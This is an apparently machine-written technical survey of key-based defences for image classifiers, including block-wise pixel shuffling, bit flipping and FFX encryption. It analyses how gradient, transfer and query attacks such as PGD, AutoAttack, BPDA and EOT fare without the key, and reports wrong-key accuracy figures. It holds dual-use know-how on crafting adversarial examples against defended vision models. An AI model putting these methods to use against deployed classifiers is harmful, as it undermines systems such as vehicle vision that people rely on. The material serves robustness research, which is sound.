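# Image classifiers trained under a secret key, and adversarial attacks made without the key

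## Adversarial examples, secret keys and what the attacker knows

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as horse, truck or frog. An attacker can often make the network choose the wrong class with high confidence by changing the image's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

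Since 2018, one line of defence has relied on a secret key, a random value that fixes the details of a scrambling procedure. The classifier's owner scrambles every training image with the key, and later scrambles every incoming image the same way before the network processes it. An attacker without the key does not know what input the network actually receives, and in the designers' own tests the standard attacks then mostly fail. The attacks may fail because the network has become less sensitive to small changes in the image, which would be robustness in the ordinary sense. Or the network may be as fragile as ever, and the attacker merely lacks the key, which could leak or which a cleverer attacker could do without.

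### What counts as a small change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given a natural image x, a measure D of the distance between two images, and a limit ε, an image x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. Many papers also require that the classifier gets x right.

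The changes that a given ε allows depend on the choice of D. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255, which programs usually rescale to the range from 0 to 1. The L-infinity norm measures the largest single difference between two such lists. Under the common limit ε = 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, but none of them by more than 8 of the 255 steps. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, so an L2 limit allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them. Values of ε under the two norms cannot be compared directly. On CIFAR-10, for example, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 permits changes with an L2 length of up to about 1.74.

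Researchers don't expect real attackers to respect these limits. Carlini and colleagues call the setting highly limited, but argue that a classifier that fails in it will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why such small changes suffice. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though ε stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the output shifts by about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because it mostly cancels out. To do damage with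 such small changes, the attacker needs some source of information about the right sign at thousands of positions.

### Attacks with and without gradients

They come from the gradient. A network with weights θ has a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the network does badly on image x with true class y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss grows. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size in that direction:

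x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

On MNIST, a test set of handwritten digits, this one step with ε = 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α, and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the limit back to it. Under ε = 8/255, a pixel value that has moved by ten steps goes back to eight. Under an L2 limit, the attacker follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole change to the permitted length. Attackers often try several random starting points within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together.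 They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture concerns attackers who have the correct gradients, which a keyed model is meant to withhold.

Other attacks require less knowledge of the target. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that networks often misclassify the same adversarial example, even when their designs and training data differ. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker can train a surrogate model, use full knowledge of it to craft adversarial examples, and try them on the target.

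The Square attack uses no gradients. It tries changes in randomly placed squares of the image, queries the target for its outputs, and keeps the changes that make the correct class less likely. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines it with three gradient-based attacks in a fixed test battery called AutoAttack, which allows Square 5,000 queries per image. Two of the other attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of PGD that set their own step size. APGD-CE uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and APGD-DLR uses a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the class. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and reduced the claimed robust accuracy by more than 10% for 13 of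 them. They present it only as a minimum test. An attacker who runs AutoAttack on a keyed model without the key follows the wrong gradient in the three gradient-based attacks.

Some defences put a step in front of the network that has no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got past them with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real step when computing the network's answer, and uses a smooth approximation of it only on the backward pass, when computing the gradient. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019), a software library of attacks, includes the same method as a ready-made wrapper. BPDA requires an approximation that resembles the real step, and the attacker must be able to run the real step forwards. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions,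 the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. An attacker without the key cannot run the real step, and so cannot use BPDA in its original form.

Other defences draw a fresh random transformation for every image. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which samples transformations at each step and follows the average gradient through them. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), another library, averages the predictions as well. A keyed model instead applies one fixed transformation to every image. An attacker who averages over guessed keys gets a gradient suited to keys in general, and it is an open question how well that gradient works against the one key in use.

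Carlini and colleagues argue that testing a defence only against standard attacks shows very little, and that a serious test needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

*Sitatapatra* (2019), which proposes building keys into a network to block transfer, restates a rule that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs laid down in 1883: a system should remain secure if everything about it becomes public except the value of a key. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to classifiers. A defender cannot count on the method staying secret, but may hold back a small piece of information if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to the network's output, because anyone can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

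Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, built a defence on the same rule. Instead of f(x), their system computes f(P(x, k)), where P is a public transformation and k is the secret key. P must not depend on the training data, or an attacker might learn P from the data. The output of P must stay hidden along with the key. They write that an attacker who could observe that output could easily discover the key, train a differentiable stand-in for P and attack through it, or apply BPDA. They therefore assume that the classifier runs on a protected server or a special chip. They also want a separate key for each application, so that each self-driving car, for example, would have its own separately trained network.

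This is a mixed case under the two conditions. Replacing an ordinary encryption key takes moments, but replacing k means retraining the network. *Sitatapatra* also expresses doubt that individual keys are practical for mass-market devices that cost a few dollars. The rule cannot settle whether an attacker can extract the key or learn something just as useful, so that has to be tested by experiment.

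### Four keyed transformations

For P, Taran and colleagues chose a permutation of the whole image. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 grey values, and the key assigns each one a new position, the same in every image. This destroys the relations between neighbouring pixels that convolutional networks depend on. Accuracy drops slightly for digits and sharply for photographs. On CIFAR-10, such a model reached only 65.16% accuracy on clean images, against 95.45% for a plain model.

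*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) therefore confined the shuffling to small blocks. Later that year, *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) added two other operations. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) defines all three most clearly. The owner cuts the image into blocks of M × M pixels and writes the values of each block, all colour channels together, as one list b(1), …, b(n). For a colour image with M = 4, the list has n = 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 entries. The owner applies the same keyed operation to every block's list and puts the blocks back in their original positions, which preserves the coarse layout of the picture.

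In pixel shuffling, the key generates a random order v of the positions 1 to n, and the new list is

b′(k) = b(vₖ)

Because the colour channels share one list, a red value can move to a green position. There are n! possible orders, about 1.2 × 10⁶¹ for n = 48. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the direction of the permutation, because AprilPyone and Kiya's equation gives b′(vₖ) = b(k), while their pseudocode gives the inverse, b′(k) = b(vₖ).

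In bit flipping, which Kiya and colleagues call negative/positive transformation, the key generates a list r of zeros and ones, half of each:

b′(k) = b(k) if rₖ = 0, and b′(k) = 255 − b(k) if rₖ = 1

Subtracting an eight-bit number from 255 inverts all its bits, hence the name. The number of possible patterns is n!/((n/2)!)². For n = 48 this is about 3.2 × 10¹³, far fewer than the number of shuffles.

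FFX encryption uses a list r of the same kind. Where rₖ = 0, the value stays the same. Where rₖ = 1, it is replaced using a format-preserving cipher, whose output has the same format as its input, here a number of up to three digits. The cipher uses a password to turn each value from 0 to 255 into a number from 0 to 999. The owner then divides by the largest value to return to the range from 0 to 1. Since there are only 256 possible inputs, the owner can encrypt them with a lookup table. AprilPyone and Kiya count the same number of keys as for bit flipping, excluding the password.

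Shuffling and flipping preserve the size of a change, so a shift of 8 steps in one value remains a shift of 8 steps. The FFX cipher usually maps neighbouring values, such as 130 and 131, to unrelated numbers, and this difference matters for attacks.

This example applies two keys to a grey block with M = 2. The block's top row is 10, 200 and its bottom row is 60, 130, so b = (10, 200, 60, 130). Suppose key K₁ yields v = (3, 1, 4, 2) and r = (1, 0, 0, 1), and key K₂ yields v = (4, 3, 2, 1) and r = (0, 1, 0, 1). For FFX, suppose the cipher's table sends 10 to 734, 130 to 58 and 200 to 921 (these entries are invented for the example).

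| Operation | Under K₁ | Under K₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 60, 10, 130, 200 | 130, 60, 200, 10 |
| Bit flipping | 245, 200, 60, 125 | 10, 55, 60, 125 |
| FFX, before rescaling | 734, 200, 60, 58 | 10, 921, 60, 58 |

Suppose the deployed model uses K₁ but the attacker guesses K₂. Assume, in the attacker's favor, that they have correctly worked out which changes would damage the network's prediction: raising its first input by 8 and lowering its fourth by 8. With pixel shuffling under K₂, the first input comes from the original fourth value and the fourth input from the original first. The attacker therefore raises 130 to 138 and lowers 10 to 2. The owner shuffles with K₁, so the network receives 60, 2, 138, 200. The changes affect its second and third inputs and leave the first and fourth as they were.

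An attack made with the wrong key fails differently under bit flipping, because the wrong key can be partly right. To raise the first input and lower the fourth under K₂, which flips the fourth but not the first, the attacker adds 8 to both original values. K₁ flips both, so the fourth input falls from 125 to 117 as intended, but the first also falls, from 245 to 237, when it should have risen. Two random bit-flipping keys agree on average at half of the positions.

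### Where the key lives, and what the attacker has

AprilPyone and Kiya describe two deployments, each with an example. In one, such as a self-driving car, the provider stores the key and applies it to every incoming image. In the other, such as an image-recognition service that other programs call over a network, the user sends a key along with the image, and the provider scrambles the image with whatever key arrives.

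Under the first arrangement, anyone who can submit an image gets an answer computed with the right key, without learning the key. Under the second, users must supply the key, much like a password, and a stranger who guesses gets answers computed with a wrong one. But every legitimate user then has the key, and a single dishonest or careless user can leak it.

Security researchers sort attackers into three loosely defined categories by what they know about the system: white-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know only what their queries return, and gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between.

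| Attacker | Weights | Training data | Method | Key | Answers under the right key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box in Carlini and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes, unless the defender can justify a small secret | yes |
| White-box in AprilPyone and Kiya | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gray-box in Taran and colleagues | not listed | yes | yes | no | yes, class labels |
| Black-box in Taran and colleagues | no | no | no | no | yes, class labels |
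| Black-box in AprilPyone and Kiya | no | not stated | yes | no | no, only under the attacker's own key |

AprilPyone and Kiya use "white-box" for the attacker in the second row, who has the trained weights and the full description of the defence but not the key. They have some justification, since they cite Carlini and colleagues, who allow for small secrets. But a reader who takes the term in its usual sense will conclude that the defence survived an attacker who knew everything, although it was not tested against one. "Gray-box" is the better name for any attacker who knows the method and the training data but not the key, with or without the weights.

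A second difference does not appear in the last column. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never obtains the model's output under the correct key. That is reasonable when users supply their own keys, but it is hard to reconcile with their first deployment, in which the provider applies the correct key to every query. Taran and colleagues let the attacker see those outputs, but do not list the weights as something the attacker has. Someone who buys a car containing the classifier and takes it apart might well obtain both the outputs and the weights.

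## What the mathematics predicts when the key is missing

Someone who has taken the classifier out of a car can compute gradients with its weights, but does not know how the car shuffles the camera's image before the network receives it. The chain rule shows exactly which mistakes this attacker makes. The mathematics also shows that, for some kinds of classifier, an attacker can get the correct gradient without the key by ignoring the stolen weights and training a plain model on the same data.

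### The gradient under the right key and under a wrong one

Let x be the image as a list of pixel values, and let g(z) be the score that the network gives the correct class when it receives the input z. Shuffling pixels amounts to multiplying x by a permutation matrix P_K, a square table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and each column. For block-wise shuffling on CIFAR-10 with M = 4, P_K has 3,072 rows and consists of one 48 × 48 permutation repeated 64 times along the diagonal, once per block. The deployed system is then

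h(x) = g(P_K x)

and the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the original image:

∇h(x) = P_Kᵀ ∇g(P_K x)

The transpose P_Kᵀ undoes the shuffle. An attacker with the key shuffles the image, computes the network's gradient at the shuffled image, and uses P_Kᵀ to move each entry of the gradient back to its pixel's original position.

A permutation gives no protection against an attacker who holds the key, because shuffling moves the entries of a gradient without changing their size, and it maps the set of changes allowed around x onto the set allowed around P_K x. With any network, the key holder can therefore do the same damage to the whole system as an attacker could do to the bare network on shuffled images, under the same ε. If a keyed model does resist a key holder, training on shuffled images must have made g less sensitive.

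An attacker who guesses the key J computes P_Jᵀ ∇g(P_J x) instead. The difference between the two gradients is the gradient mismatch, and it splits exactly into two parts:

∇h(x) − P_Jᵀ ∇g(P_J x) = P_Kᵀ [∇g(P_K x) − ∇g(P_J x)] + (P_Kᵀ − P_Jᵀ) ∇g(P_J x)

The part in square brackets arises because the attacker takes the gradient at the wrong point, an image shuffled differently from the training images. The rest arises because the attacker then moves the gradient's entries back to the wrong pixels.

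A two-pixel example shows both errors. Suppose g(z) = (z₁ − 0.5)², so the network ignores its second input. Let the true key leave the pixels in place, let the guessed key swap them, and take x = (0.2, 0.9). The true gradient is (−0.6, 0). The attacker computes the gradient at (0.9, 0.2), gets (0.8, 0), and swaps the entries back to obtain (0, 0.8), so the attack changes a pixel that has no effect. If the attacker corrected only the mapping, the result would be (0.8, 0), and the attack would change the right pixel in the wrong direction.

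The wrong-point error is zero if g is linear, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. It is also zero if all the values within each block are equal, because the two shuffles then produce the same input. A patch of grey wall comes close to this, but a patch of blue sky does not, even though its pixels are nearly identical, because the shuffle mixes the three colour channels and swaps blue values with red ones. For a deep network, little more can be proved. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error is at most β times the distance between P_K x and P_J x. That distance is usually far larger than any permitted change to the image, so the bound rules out very little.

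Running PGD for more steps does not help either, because each step improves the attack against g(P_J x), which nobody has deployed, and adds no information about K.

The same formula covers other keyed transformations. Bit flipping multiplies each value by +1 or −1 and adds a constant, so a diagonal matrix of signs replaces P_K. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) generalised their earlier defence. They first rewrite the image in another form, for example as a sum of wave patterns (the discrete cosine transform), then apply the keyed operation to the coefficients and transform back. When the operation is a permutation or a set of sign flips, the three steps together are again one matrix that preserves Euclidean length, and its transpose maps the gradient back to the original image.

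The gradient passes through pixel shuffling undamaged, and the attacker lacks only the matrix. The key has been described as preventing the attacker from back-propagating gradients, which overstates the obstacle. Pixel shuffling therefore differs from the defences that BPDA was built to defeat, whose preprocessing has no useful gradient for anyone. FFX encryption partly belongs with those defences, because a lookup table has no derivative. The formula holds for FFX only on the half of the values that the cipher leaves unchanged.

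### Gradients for training and gradients for attack

AprilPyone and Kiya support their defence with a pair of inequalities about gradients. The more important one states that, for two keys K₁ and K₂,

∇θ L(f(t(x, K₁)), y) ≉ ∇θ L(f(t(x, K₂)), y)

where t is the keyed transformation, f is the network with weights θ, and ≉ means "not approximately equal". They offer it as an observation, without proof, and conclude that a model works well only under the key used in training.

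These are training gradients, taken with respect to the weights. An attack needs the gradient with respect to the image, as AprilPyone and Kiya write later in the same paper. The two can behave differently. For a linear score g(z) = w · z, where z is the shuffled image, the gradient with respect to the weights is z, so it differs whenever two keys shuffle the image differently. The gradient with respect to z is w under both keys. Weight gradients also differ between any two unrelated photographs in a classifier with no defence. The inequality may well be true of real networks, but an argument about attacks has to start from the gradient with respect to the image, P_Kᵀ ∇g(P_K x).

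### Four pixels and a linear score

A small example shows how much a wrong key weakens an attack. Let g(z) = w · z with w = (3, −1, 2, 1), and suppose the attacker knows these weights and wants to lower the score while changing no pixel by more than ε. Because g is linear, only the wrong mapping can weaken the attack.

With the right key, the attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. This reduces the score by (3 + 1 + 2 + 1)ε = 7ε, the largest reduction possible within the limit.

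With a guessed key, the network still receives three downward steps and one upward step, but in a different order. The result depends only on which weight receives the upward step.

| Weight that receives the upward step | Number of keys, out of 24 | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| −1, as intended | 6 | −7ε |
| 1 | 6 | −3ε |
| 2 | 6 | −ε |
| 3 | 6 | +ε |

The average reduction is 2.5ε over all 24 keys, or about 2.3ε without the right key. Five of the wrong keys work as well as the right one, so the attacker needs only a key that puts the signs in the right places. Another six of the wrong keys make the attack backfire.

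An attacker can also average the gradient over all keys, as EOT does. Each weight appears at each position equally often, so the average is (1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25). Because this average is the same at every pixel, the attack darkens the whole image evenly. Lowering every pixel by ε reduces the score by (3 − 1 + 2 + 1)ε = 5ε, which is twice what a random guess achieves and about 70% of the full effect.

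These weights help the attacker because most of them are positive. In general, with n pixels, the right key yields ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A random key yields (ε/n)(p − q)S on average, where S is the sum of the weights and p and q are the numbers of positive and negative weights. The averaged gradient yields ε|S|. With w = (3, −1, −3, 1), the right key still yields 8ε, but a random key yields zero on average, and the averaged gradient also yields zero.

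Only experiments can show which case a trained image network resembles. At one extreme, all 3,072 entries of the gradient have the same size, half of those in each block are positive, and the blocks share no pattern. An attack made with a wrong key then moves the score up or down by about √3,072 ≈ 55 units, compared with 3,072 for the right key, so it is little better than random noise. At the other extreme, the gradient has a single sign throughout each block, and every key works.

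Under block-wise shuffling, an attacker who averages the gradient over keys keeps somewhat more than overall brightness, because averaging blurs the gradient within each block but not between blocks. For a linear score on CIFAR-10 with M = 4, the attacker keeps one number per block, which gives an 8 × 8 map of where to lighten and where to darken. With M = 2, the map has 256 entries. In a nonlinear network, the averaged gradient can also depend on a pixel's brightness, but never on its position within the block, because the average over all shuffles treats every position alike.

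In practice the attacker can only sample the keys. AprilPyone and Kiya summed gradients over 30 of them, which reduces chance variation by a factor of only about 5.5, the square root of 30. If the blurred signal is weaker than the remaining noise, the noise mostly determines the direction of the attack.

This attacker does worse against bit flipping. Exactly half of the keys flip any given position, so for a linear score the positive and negative contributions cancel and the average gradient is zero, whatever the weights are. A single random guess at the key also achieves nothing on average.

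### Training a model in place of guessing

So far the attacker has used the stolen weights with a wrong key. The attacker could instead train a plain model on the same data and attack that. For least-squares regression, this works perfectly.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give the derivation in a few lines, for any change of coordinates that preserves lengths and angles. Shuffling pixels is one such change. Let the table X hold one training image per column and let y hold the labels. Gradient descent with step size η updates the weights by

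w(t+1) = w(t) − η X (Xᵀ w(t) − y)

The defender runs the same procedure on the shuffled images P_K X and obtains weights u(t). Suppose that at some step u(t) = P_K w(t), so that the keyed weights are the plain weights in shuffled order. If both runs start from zero, this is true at the beginning. Because P_Kᵀ P_K is the identity, the next step gives

u(t+1) = P_K w(t) − η P_K X (Xᵀ P_Kᵀ P_K w(t) − y) = P_K w(t+1)

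The relation therefore holds after every step of training. For a new image x, the key cancels out, and the keyed system computes u · (P_K x) = w · x, the same value as the plain model.

In the four-pixel example, suppose the defender trained a keyed model in this way and its weights, (3, −1, 2, 1), were stolen. An attacker who pairs these weights with a random key lowers the score by 2.5ε on average. A second attacker, who has never seen the weights but has the training data, can train a plain model. This gives the second attacker the true gradient of the deployed system, which is enough to lower the score by the full 7ε.

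An attacker with both sets of weights can even work out the key, because the stolen list contains the plain list's four distinct values in shuffled order. AprilPyone and Kiya write that nobody can extract the key from the training data or from the model, but for this simple model, an attacker can extract it from the two together. Throughout this training, the weight gradients differ from key to key, as AprilPyone and Kiya's inequality requires, yet the attack transfers completely.

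### How far the cancellation extends

The argument requires a training procedure that commutes with the transformation. This means that a model trained on transformed images must make the same predictions on transformed test images as a model trained on the original images makes on the original test images. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) studies learning algorithms that have this property for rotations of the data, but does not concern attacks.

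Ng proved this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The proof shows that rotating the weights along with the data leaves the quantity that training maximises unchanged. Since the maximum is unique, the solution for the rotated data must be the original solution rotated in the same way.

Ng's definition covers rotations but excludes reflections. Half of all permutations count as reflections, but the proof relies only on the preservation of lengths and angles, so it covers them too. Ng also lists algorithms without the property, such as logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. This exception does not help pixel shuffling as a defense, because a sum of absolute values changes when pixel values are mixed together but not when they are only reordered.

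Among the algorithms that do have the property, Ng includes multilayer neural networks, without proof and on condition that their starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. Li and colleagues supply a proof for fully connected networks, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel. They require three things:

- The model must be able to absorb the transformation into its weights. A fully connected first layer with weights W can, because W P_Kᵀ applied to the shuffled image gives the same result as W applied to the original.
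- The update rule must treat the transformed weights and data as it treated the original ones.
- The distribution of starting weights must look the same after the transformation.

If all three hold, each step preserves the relation between the plain and keyed weights, as in least squares, for a network of any depth and width. Bit flipping fits this scheme once the pixel values are centred on 127.5, because subtracting a pixel value from 255 then only reverses the sign of the centred value.

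| Training procedure | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping, centred values | Sign flips of cosine coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares by gradient descent from zero | key cancels | key cancels | key cancels |
| Logistic regression, squared penalty | key cancels | key cancels | key cancels |
| Fully connected network, stochastic gradient descent, Gaussian starting weights | key cancels in distribution | key cancels in distribution | key cancels in distribution |
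| Fully connected network, Adam, independent symmetric starting weights | key cancels in distribution | key cancels in distribution | not in general |
| Convolutional network | not in general | no proof either way | no proof either way |

(Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.)

Li and colleagues prove that keyed and plain networks are equivalent "in distribution", meaning that the key doesn't change which functions training can produce or how likely each one is. Individual networks, keyed or plain, still end up as different functions when they start from different random weights. An attack made on one plain network therefore succeeds against a keyed network as often, on average, as against a second plain network trained from a fresh random start. For fully connected networks, pixel shuffling protects against this attacker no better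 than retraining would.

### What could stop an attack from transferring

If adversarial examples made on a plain model fail against a keyed one, something other than this result must explain the failure. Three possible explanations are the design of the network, information lost in the transformation, and the randomness of training.

Convolutional networks violate the first of the three requirements. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image and applies the same weights everywhere. To undo a shuffle within 4 × 4 blocks, the filter would need different weights at different positions in the block, and would sometimes need pixels outside its window. (A vision transformer, whose first layer applies one linear map to each patch of the image, can absorb the shuffle exactly when patches and blocks coincide.)

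Li and colleagues prove that the difference matters with a toy problem. Each image is a ring of d pixels, all black except two white ones that are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel, and the learner must say which. Any learner that commutes with permutations needs at least d/10 training examples, or 79 for a 784-pixel image, before its expected error can fall to one quarter. Such a learner has no built-in notion of adjacency. If a test image's white pixels were black in every training image, there is usually a reordering of the pixels that leaves the training images unchanged but turns an adjacent pair into a separated one. The learner has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. A two-layer convolutional network that fits its training examples has a 99% chance of solving the problem perfectly from fewer than nine examples, however large d is.

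So convolutional training does not, in general, commute with shuffling, and the proof that attacks transfer fully no longer applies. There is also no proof that transfer fails. The theorem concerns how many training examples a learner needs, and two networks that need different numbers of examples may still be vulnerable to the same attacks.

Accuracy figures show the same departure in practice. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Taran and colleagues' classifier had an error rate of 21% when trained plainly and 47.03% when trained under a whole-image permutation. The owner can reverse the permutation, so it discards no information, and if training had commuted with it, the error would have stayed near 21%, apart from random variation between runs. Shuffling within blocks reduces accuracy much less. AprilPyone and Kiya report 91.84% accuracy for M = 4, against 95.45% for a plain model.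 By this rough measure, training comes closest to commuting in the keyed networks that people would actually deploy.

Some transformations do lose information. One that Taran and colleagues describe keeps only a secret selection of values and discards the rest. The gradient of the deployed system is zero at every discarded position, so changes there have no effect. This protection is only partial under an L-infinity bound, because the attacker may change every value at once. If the key keeps half of the values, half of the changes still reach the network. A plain surrogate serves the attacker better here than one that reads a different random half of the values, which gives useful gradients at only about a quarter of all positions, or half of those the target reads.

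FFX encryption scatters the values out of order. The owner can still recover each one, but no linear layer can restore the order. Even a fully connected network cannot absorb the encryption into its first layer, so the proof of cancellation fails for FFX whatever the network's design.

Of the reasons an attack made without the key might fail on a keyed model, randomness in training is the least interesting to a defender and the easiest to overlook. Attacks transfer imperfectly even between two plain models. A transfer test on keyed models therefore needs the transfer rate between plain models as a baseline, and only a drop below that rate can count as an effect of the key.

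### Gradient alignment

The three candidates act through one quantity, at least for small changes. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approximate the target's loss by a straight line around the image and ask how much it rises when the attacker follows a surrogate's gradient. Write a for the surrogate's loss gradient and b for the target's, both with respect to the original image. Under an L2 limit the rise is

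ε (a · b) / ‖a‖ = ε ‖b‖ cos(a, b)

An attacker using the target's own gradient would achieve ε‖b‖. The fraction of this that remains after transfer is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In the linear example, a plain least-squares model has an alignment of 1 with the keyed system. The gradient averaged over all keys has an alignment of 0.65, and a randomly guessed key has 0.42 on average.

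The formula has a separate factor for each of the two explanations for a failed attack. The factor ‖b‖ measures the deployed system's sensitivity, and a small value means the system is robust in the ordinary sense. The cosine measures how good the attacker's information is. Someone who only sees that an attack made without the key failed cannot tell the two explanations apart. The defender can, by computing b with the key and comparing its size with that of a plain model's gradient. Permuting a gradient does not change its size, so the key does not distort the comparison. However, Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models produced by the same learning algorithm, which here means the same network design and training recipe.

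Alignment also explains why a low success rate for wrong-key attacks gives no reason to expect a low one for transfer attacks from a surrogate trained under the attacker's own key J. In a wrong-key attack, the attacker runs the stolen network on images shuffled with a key it was not trained on. The surrogate, however, is used with the key it was trained on, so its gradient P_Jᵀ ∇g_J(P_J x) is that of a working classifier of the original image. If the surrogate and the target network respond to the same features of that image, their gradients can align even though their keys are unrelated.

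Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten eights and nines, using linear classifiers, kernel methods, random forests and small fully connected networks. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times. When alignment was higher, the adversarial changes were more similar, and transfer attacks came closer to doing as much damage as attacks made on the target itself. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data transferred about as well as those trained on all of it, and strongly regularised surrogates, whose training penalises complicated functions, did better on average than complicated ones. The same pattern appeared in a test on Android malware. No target in these evasion tests was a convolutional network or had a key. The formula is also an approximation that becomes less reliable as ε grows or the loss curves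 more sharply.

For deep convolutional networks, the central claim on each side is a conjecture. The defender conjectures that networks trained under different keys rely on different patterns of neighbouring values, so their gradients with respect to the original image are nearly at right angles. The attacker conjectures that the networks learn much the same function, because they fit the same labels to the same photographs. The accuracy figures for M = 4 give some support to the attacker's conjecture, since models with 95.45% and 91.84% accuracy must both be right on at least 87.29% of the test images. But an attacker uses the gradients, and two functions can agree on nearly every photograph while their gradients around each one point in different directions.

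## Measurements of accuracy under a wrong key, and searches for the right one

An attacker who steals a keyed model's weights but not its key can feed it images scrambled with another key. The model's accuracy on those images is the simplest measure of how much it depends on the right key, and measuring it requires no gradients. Low accuracy means the attacker cannot reproduce the deployed system's outputs by making up a key, but an attack made on a separately trained model may still succeed, as the least-squares example showed.

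### Accuracy under random keys

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of 100,000 wrong keys on one model. The paper's defence, LINAC, fits a small neural network to each image and gives the classifier that network's inner activations instead of the pixel colours. The key is a 64-bit integer that seeds the random choices in the fitting. With the right key, the model classified 93.08% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With random keys, each tried on 100 test images, accuracy averaged around 30% and reached 57% for the best key.

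A score on 100 images is only a rough estimate of a key's accuracy. If every key had a true accuracy of exactly 30%, the best of 100,000 scores would still be about 50% by chance. Ten keys scored 54% or more, which chance is unlikely to explain, so some wrong keys are better than others. The key that scored 57% would still probably do worse on new images. The sample also covers a tiny part of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible keys, so it is a much better guide to a typical wrong key than to the best one.

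Rusu and colleagues concluded that the classifier's decision boundaries depend on the key, and that guessing does not give an attacker a usable substitute for the transformation. Their figures support this for blind guessing.

A network that fails under wrong keys is also useful to an owner who worries about theft, a use usually called access control. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) proposed pixel shuffling for this purpose. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021) compared all three block-wise transformations and averaged the wrong-key accuracy over 100 random keys. Both papers used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that reached 95.45% accuracy without a key.

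| Transformation and year of test | Block size M | Right key (%) | Wrong key (%) | Plain images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling, 2020 | 2 | 94.70 | 25.84 | 34.39 |
| Pixel shuffling, 2020 | 4 | 92.26 | 20.01 | 27.11 |
| Pixel shuffling, 2020 | 8 | 86.98 | 14.98 | 15.70 |
| Pixel shuffling, 2021 | 2 | 94.76 | 36.55 | 31.43 |
| Pixel shuffling, 2021 | 4 | 92.58 | 20.15 | 27.77 |
| Bit flipping, 2021 | 2 | 95.32 | 19.40 | 13.91 |
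| Bit flipping, 2021 | 4 | 93.41 | 12.50 | 12.17 |
| FFX encryption, 2021 | 2 | 93.80 | 14.67 | 38.84 |
| FFX encryption, 2021 | 4 | 92.29 | 18.45 | 37.06 |

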